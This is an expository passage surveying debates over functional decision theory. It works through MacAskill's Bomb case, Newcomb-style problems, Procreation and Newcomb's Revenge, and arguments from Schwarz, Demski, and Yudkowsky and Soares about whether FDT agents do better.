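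An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor predicted her choice by simulating her, and put the bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was "Right". The predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, left a note saying that she had predicted "Right" and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

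Followers of CDT and EDT take Right. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left and burns. On his account, she takes Left because if her function's output were "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, the Left box would be empty, and she would save $100.

Bomb has the structure of Blackmail, with $100 in place of the blackmailer's demand, death in place of exposure, and an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × D, while a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs almost exactly $100. So an FDT agent takes Left only if D is less than about $10²⁶. Someone who would run a one-in-a-billion risk of burning to death to save $100 has a D of at most $100 billion, far below this limit. But if she would not accept any risk of such a death for any amount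 of money, FDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay objected that tiny chances of terrible outcomes distort people's judgement. Most people would not press a button that paid them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This removes the terrible outcome, but FDT would still violate the principle. By the formula for Blackmail, an FDT agent would choose a certain loss of $1,000 over a certain loss of $100 whenever the predictor's error rate was below 1 in 11.

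### The hitchhiker and the lost bet

Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the passenger is already safe when he decides. Anyone who thinks he should pay must therefore reject the principle. It also requires taking both boxes when both are transparent and full. MacAskill can accept that paying is the wrong act, because he distinguishes the right act from the right sort of person to be. He thinks it can still be good to be someone who pays.

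People may also have reasons for wanting the passenger to pay that have nothing to do with FDT. The driver saved his life and expected something in return, so leaving without paying looks like ingratitude or a broken promise. Bentham's Bulldog describes a case without any such debt. Everyone has fallen into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Thirty years after you wake up, FDT tells you to cut off your leg, though nothing you do now could change the fact that you were woken. Someone who thinks the passenger should pay but the sleeper should keep her leg is probably relying on gratitude or promises, so her view of the passenger gives little support to FDT.

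The commenter Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, gave an example that does not depend on gratitude. A good predictor offers an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, but he pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid him had they lost. The bet has no effect on the rest of the agent's life. If she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she will refuse to pay whenever she loses, so the predictor will not pay her when she wins. She gets nothing from an offer that is worth 50 cents on average to someone who pays when she loses.

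This case is more like Bomb than Parfit's hitchhiker is, because the loser, like the agent facing the bomb, has received nothing in return for what she gives up. It makes Guaranteed Payoffs look less obvious. But unlike the agent in Bomb, the loser agreed to a bet, and many people think she should pay for that reason alone.

Demski also compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes Vaniver, who similarly likened MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

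Both comparisons show that a policy can be good even though it occasionally ends in disaster. But the gambler has already placed her bet and the passengers cannot get off the plane, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane is going to crash. Demski answers that a decision problem is incomplete unless it includes some way of putting agents into the situation, and that we should judge their choices by the odds before they enter it. This standard is coherent, but anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will reject it, so the comparison with the gambler cannot show that Guaranteed Payoffs is wrong.

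### What the simulation sees

MacAskill specifies that the predictor simulated the agent, but not what the simulation saw. One commenter on his essay pointed out that FDT's verdict depends on this. Suppose the simulation saw an empty Left box and took it, since Left was free. The agent now sees a bomb in Left, so she knows that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never computed her function's output for the case where she sees a bomb, so an FDT agent takes Right and survives.

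An FDT agent who sees a bomb in Left takes Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb. A reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog asked why the agent would not follow the rule "take Left, unless you see a bomb there". If the simulation sees a bomb, this rule makes it take Right, so the predictor puts a real bomb in Left. Someone who follows the rule will survive but will almost always have to pay $100.

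If the simulation sees exactly what the agent sees, the agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Some defenders think this justifies taking Left. The simulation always sees a bomb, while a real agent who would take Left sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. By taking Left, she saves the real agent $100.

This argument assumes that the simulation cares about the real agent. Suppose instead that she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. The commenter who raised the ambiguity thought this version of Bomb was a successful objection to updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, as a theory for human beings. A follower of UDT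 values whole histories of the world, and nothing in them marks one person as "me", so the theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness.

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before she looked. The first commenter agreed, but said that she had not bound herself and that it was now rational for her to take Right. In 2026, a commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog argued that such selfishness is a problem for every decision theory. Suppose a machine is about to copy a selfish CDT agent. One copy will choose between having one scoop of ice cream and giving the other copy two. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to give the two scoops away, since she might be the one who gets them. Afterwards, the copy who chooses keeps the one scoop. This shows that selfish people can have reason to bind their future selves, but not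 that someone who has failed to do so should take Left and burn to death.

Bentham's Bulldog tries to avoid the issue by stipulating that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is not the simulation. The same commenter replies that if the agent can notice this difference and act on it, the simulation will no longer predict her actions well.

### Bomb*

Bomb*, a July 2026 version of the case, avoids most of these questions. The predictor forecast what the agent would do in exactly this situation, on seeing a bomb in Left, and the one-in-a-trillion-trillion error rate applies to that forecast. Nothing in the description requires a simulation, so the agent has no special reason to think she is in one. Both boxes are transparent, so she does not have to trust a note. In place of the $100 charge, which would mean little to the last person in the universe, Right contains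 a glitter bomb that will take her hours to clean up. An FDT agent takes Left unless burning to death is at least about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning.

A defender can still question whether the situation is real. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one defender of taking Left wrote that critics assume the bomb is really there, and that the question is instead what the agent's function outputs on seeing a bomb, whether or not she ever sees one. Another commenter gave the example of a program that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma by copying its opponent's last move. If someone showed it a false record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated, it would still cooperate next, even though it could never have played that way.

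This explains how a prediction can depend on someone's response to a situation that never occurs, but the bomb can still be real. Once in 10²⁴ cases, someone who would take Left does face a bomb, and we can stipulate that Bomb* is one of those cases. Under FDT, the agent should still take Left.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends this verdict, without denying that the bomb is real, by comparing the original Bomb to a ransomware attack. The attacker encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay $100 to recover it. A company that refuses to pay will almost never be attacked, and if the attacker mispredicts and attacks, the company loses its data but its policy was still a good one. The comparison makes refusal look more sensible than it is in Bomb, since a real company might expect further attacks, which its refusal could deter. MacAskill ruled out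 any such benefit by making the agent the last person in the universe.

According to the same post, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and the word "rational" probably doesn't settle which of them is correct. If it doesn't, Guaranteed Payoffs is not the neutral premise that Schwarz lacked, because it already requires the agent to judge her options by the branch she is in.

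## Whether followers of the theory do better

Someone who finds FDT's advice in Bomb terrible might still follow the theory if FDT agents do better in life overall. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for FDT mainly on the claim that these agents do better, which they call the argument from utility.

### The argument from utility

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, followers of CDT and EDT almost always find box B empty, while followers of FDT almost always find it full. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that leaving the $1,000 behind works, however odd it looks. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

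Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this argument to an appeal to dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse than another in every state of the world. Taking both boxes dominates taking one, but only if the prediction stays fixed when the choice changes, as CDT assumes. Each theory has its own version of dominance, so they want to compare the theories by utility instead.

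The argument is related to an old objection to CDT, "Why ain'cha rich?", for which *Newcomb University* cites David Lewis's 1981 discussion. Causal decision theorists often reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this reply assumes one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by utility, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he finds several measures of utility in the FDT paper. Sometimes Yudkowsky and Soares mean what FDT agents get over their lives, and sometimes the average over many repetitions of one dilemma. They also speak of expected utility without saying at what point the agent expects it. Elsewhere they count only "fair" problems, or include what the agent would have received in other possible worlds.

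Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on the measure used. Suppose 100 FDT agents and 100 CDT agents face the transparent boxes, and the predictor is right about 99 of each group.

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 99 get $1,000,000 each | 1 gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| CDT agents | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Among agents who see a full box, those who follow CDT get $1,000 more than those who follow FDT. Schwarz calls this an obvious sense in which CDT agents do better. He says the same about agents who see an empty box, but that is true only in his version of the problem, where an FDT agent would leave the $1,000 even if the box were empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000 and gets the same amount as a CDT agent.

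FDT agents still have the higher average, because an agent's theory affects how likely she is to find the box full. Schwarz acknowledged to a reader in 2019 that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, but admits he cannot prove this.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle by simulation which theory's followers do better. He started with 3,000 agents, half following each theory, who faced the transparent boxes 100 times per generation. The more an agent earned, the more likely it was to reproduce. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents quickly took over. When Topper chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, they took over in three of six runs. If the predictor is too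 unreliable for one-boxing to earn more, an FDT agent also takes both boxes, and neither theory has an advantage.

Reproduction in this simulation depends on total earnings, so the simulation already measures success by the average in the last column of the table. A causal decision theorist would have predicted the same result.

### Cases where FDT agents do worse

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always get the most utility over their lifetimes. He imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will. If somebody is waiting to punish FDT agents, the engineer should not build one. Schwarz then describes a case, Procreation, in which nobody punishes anyone.

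A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure it would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist, so FDT tells her to have the child. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is happy.

Let a happy life be worth G to her, a miserable life be worth M, and never existing be worth zero. Let p be the probability that her father's choice came from the same function facing the same problem. The output "have a child" is worth M, and the output "stay childless" is worth (1 − p)G. Under FDT, she should have a child if p is greater than 1 − M/G. If a miserable life is 80% as good as a happy one, p only has to be above 20%.

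Heighn, a defender of FDT, objected in January 2022 that the two agents face different problems. The CDT agent can live happily by staying childless, but an FDT agent who stayed childless would not exist. In Heighn's altered version, Procreation*, each agent's father followed the same theory as his child. FDT agents are then miserable, and CDT agents mostly don't exist.

This objection describes the FDT agent's options as she herself would. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent already exists and would be happy if she stayed childless. Procreation* favours FDT only if we count people who were never born. In Schwarz's original case, even counting them doesn't favour FDT, because the father followed FDT whatever theory his daughter follows, so an engineer choosing a theory for the daughter would choose CDT.

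James, the commenter who had challenged Schwarz about Blackmail, thought Procreation was paradoxical. He argued that the father's existence did not depend on the father's own choice, so FDT would have told the father to stay childless. Schwarz replied that the case says only that the agent has *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle it without any paradox. If the father had the same belief about his own father, FDT gave him the same reason to have a child. The belief cannot be true of every generation back to the first, but each generation could still find it probable.

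Another reader suggested a more everyday case, which Schwarz revised. Fred walks Alice's dog, and on Monday she pays him $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him she had read the FDT paper and worked out that FDT recommends returning the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. According to FDT, Fred ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he doesn't, so he returns it. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20, because Alice's payment depended on what FDT recommends and not on whether Fred follows it.

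Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), added a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, and the transparent box again holds $1,000. This time, a demon has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes *in the original Newcomb's problem*. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and both FDT and CDT agents do. But because FDT agents would take one box in the original problem, they leave with $1,000, while CDT agents leave with $1,001,000.

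### Is Newcomb's Revenge a fair test?

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated a case like this. They grant that no theory does best in every problem, and give the example of a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They claim that FDT does best in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand (and her beliefs are accurate). Newcomb's Revenge is not fair in this sense because the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem.

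*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also excludes Revenge, by considering only problems in which others can simulate the agent's actions but know nothing about her decision theory. This has to mean her actions in the same problem, because the demon in Revenge could work by simulating her action in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally fair. One demon gives a million dollars to people disposed to take one box, and the other gives it to people disposed to take two. In his referee report, he also asked what "depends" means in the definition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. A causal decision theorist will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control.

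One can define fairness without assuming that FDT is correct. A problem is fair if the average amount people receive in it depends only on how they are disposed to act in it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the average amount depends only on whether people take one box or two, as a causal decision theorist can agree. Revenge is unfair because two people who both take both boxes can receive very different amounts.

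However, it allows both Procreation and the case of Alice and Fred. Anyone in Fred's position who returns the money ends up with $11 and anyone who keeps it has $20, whatever theory he follows, and FDT tells him to return it. Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty. If someone punishes everybody who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses. They suggest comparing her with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*. Heighn's Procreation* makes the same kind of adjustment by changing the father's theory along with the child's. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled, general way to make such adjustments.

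Even a satisfactory definition of a fair problem would not show that the rational choice is the one that does best in fair problems. MacAskill argues that it begs the question to say FDT does better in the classic cases, because each theory has its own account of expected utility.

A reader of Schwarz's post gave a more practical answer, arguing that people constantly judge each other's characters to decide how far to trust one another, and that this resembles Newcomb's problem. The reader added that demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replied that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, pleasure or years in prison, but that real people also care about others and about their own integrity.

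Whether one-boxers do better depends on how often agents face each problem. Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate in both Newcomb's problem and Revenge. Being a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem then gains an agent $979,000 on average each time she faces that problem, and costs her $980,000 on average each time she faces Revenge. On average, she gains overall if she faces Newcomb's problem even slightly more often than Revenge.

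An FDT agent can take this into account, because the demon in Revenge models her output for Newcomb's problem. If she thought such demons were more common than ordinary predictors, then under FDT she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So Revenge shows that one-boxers can do worse, but not that FDT agents must be one-boxers in a world full of such demons.

### Judging acts and judging procedures

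MacAskill thinks that talk of "getting the most utility" confuses a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is the standard an act must meet to be right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing. In chess, for example, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she would play badly if she thought only about checkmate. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

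On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would give an agent the most utility over her life. He finds it odd to treat CDT and EDT as FDT's rivals, since they are criteria for judging acts. He also doesn't think FDT is the best procedure. In a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake, a parent would hope her daughter followed some other theory. A parent who could see inside Newcomb's opaque box would hope her daughter followed CDT and took both boxes. And since nobody can do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment, people need rough rules.

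*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposes replacing FDT with Global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else one can evaluate. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Other people can often tell what someone is like, and they give a cooperative person more chances to cooperate. MacAskill denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since the act of cooperating is irrational and the disposition to cooperate is rational.

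Demski was puzzled that MacAskill could accept this much and still see no sense in which FDT agents do better. Global CDT can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input, and the best output in Bomb is "Left", since the prediction depends on it. MacAskill can agree and still say that taking Left is the wrong act. But an agent standing in front of the bomb then has conflicting verdicts on her algorithm's output and her act, and she can take only one box.

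Demski thinks the best procedure should lead to the best acts, and that a theory on which it doesn't is defective. He says a CDT agent who could choose a theory for later problems would often prefer FDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT does not and think this kind of inconsistency over time is rational.

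The contrast is not quite as sharp as Demski suggests. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent would change her method for future dilemmas but keep using CDT in any that had already begun, so she would not become a full FDT agent. They claim only that, as far as they know, FDT agents would endorse FDT in fair problems. An FDT agent on her way to a town that burned FDT agents would also have reason to change her theory.

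### Prior expected utility

Demski also offered a precise measure of success, prior expected utility. A policy assigns a choice to each thing the agent might observe, and its score is its expected utility under the probabilities that held before she observed anything. On his interpretation, FDT "does better" because it is supposed to choose the policy with the highest score, as UDT does. He agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares should have given a setting in which this claim was exact.

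His own setting is the single-player extensive-form game, a tree in which either the player or chance moves at each branching point and each path ends in a payoff. CDT requires the player to make the best choice from her current position. UDT requires her to follow the plan with the highest average payoff over the whole tree, even if it includes a terrible move on some very unlikely branch. Comparing the plans doesn't require counterpossibles.

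In such a game, payoffs depend only on moves, so nobody can punish a player for her theory. Demski concludes that his measure needs no separate notion of fairness. Newcomb's Revenge could still appear if the game tree also included the choice in Newcomb's problem. The best plan would then depend on how likely each problem was.

MacAskill replied with an example about choosing a sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado to hummus, but he has now tasted both and knows he prefers hummus. If he maximised expected utility using his earlier beliefs, he would choose avocado, which is absurd.

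Demski answered that this compares acts when it should compare policies. Suppose MacAskill had thought he was 60% likely to prefer avocado to hummus. Suppose also that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 and the other is worth 4. The policy of always choosing avocado then has an expected value of 7.6. The policy of choosing whichever he turns out to prefer is worth 10, and since he turned out to prefer hummus, following it means eating hummus now.

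A difference between the cases answers the objection. Tasting the sandwiches tells MacAskill what he likes, but his policy doesn't affect what he learns. In Bomb and the transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what she is likely to see, so the best policy can include an act that looks bad given what she sees.

Prior expected utility is well defined in these games, but anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will reject it as the standard for choosing an act. Demski grants that CDT and EDT are also optimal by their own standards, so he gives weight to whether a theory endorses itself.

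### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz admits that refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin seem advantageous, and asks whether evolution should have favoured people who behave this way. He thinks evolution could have produced this behaviour by changing what people want, without changing how they decide.

In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins serve one year if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose one twin, Twinky, cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, so she wants to minimise the total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years when Twinky stays silent and ten when she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT can recommend it. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather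 be exposed than pay a blackmailer.

Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent who cares about others if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

Heighn replied that this changes the problem instead of solving it, because a decision problem includes what the agent wants. James added that adjusting an agent's goals to rescue its decision theory abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. Schwarz accepts that the problem has changed, but argues that agents with these wider concerns often do better even by selfish standards. For example, if both twins care about each other, each serves one year instead of five.

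Schwarz has a good explanation of how CDT agents could come to cooperate, but Heighn is right that it does not show what a selfish agent should do. The new desires can also leave an agent worse off. Twinky is indifferent between confessing and staying silent if she knows that the other prisoner will confess, so she might serve ten years for a stranger. A selfish FDT agent would confess unless she thought the stranger's choice depended on the same function as hers. An FDT agent would also pay a blackmailer who makes no predictions, while someone with pride might refuse.

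### Committing oneself in advance

The July 2026 post that introduced Bomb* tries to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational choices. It treats FDT as a theory of commitment, separate from decision theory. Everyone agrees that committing in advance to refuse blackmail can be beneficial. The post therefore proposes making a "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left in Bomb* out of loyalty to her past self, even though it is a terrible choice by CDT's standards.

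This is close to MacAskill's view that an irrational act can come from a rational disposition. But the post criticises Global CDT for splitting what should be a single principle into separate judgements of rules, dispositions and acts, and claims that it fails in some cases that an agent did not foresee. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks an agent for money. Had it landed heads, he would have given her a larger sum if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. If the laws of physics had already determined that the coin would land tails, heads was never possible. An agent who judges her dispositions by what she now knows therefore sees no benefit in being disposed to pay. An agent who has made the great commitment asks what she would have committed to before she knew about the coin, and pays.

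According to the post, it is true by definition that one should make the great commitment. But a CDT agent has no reason to commit now for the sake of predictions that someone has already made. The post replies that almost nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true, but only as a fact about our world, not by definition. Newcomb's Revenge raises the same difficulty, because whether one gains by becoming a one-boxer depends on which demons one is likely to meet.

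Schwarz had already argued in 2022 that binding oneself is not the same as deciding. Someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should, if she can, bind herself to take one box before the demon makes its prediction. He is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs this ability. But on his view, binding turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. She is not making a decision when she takes one box, so her act does not support the claim that one-boxing is the rational choice.

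The post and Schwarz therefore agree that CDT could be right about which acts are rational even if people benefit from binding themselves to act otherwise. But they would describe the person facing the bomb differently. In the post, she weighs the options again, reaches for the safe box and finds that she cannot betray her past self. By Schwarz's account, if she really cannot take the safe box, she has no decision to make. If she can take it, she is not bound, and taking it is rational according to CDT.
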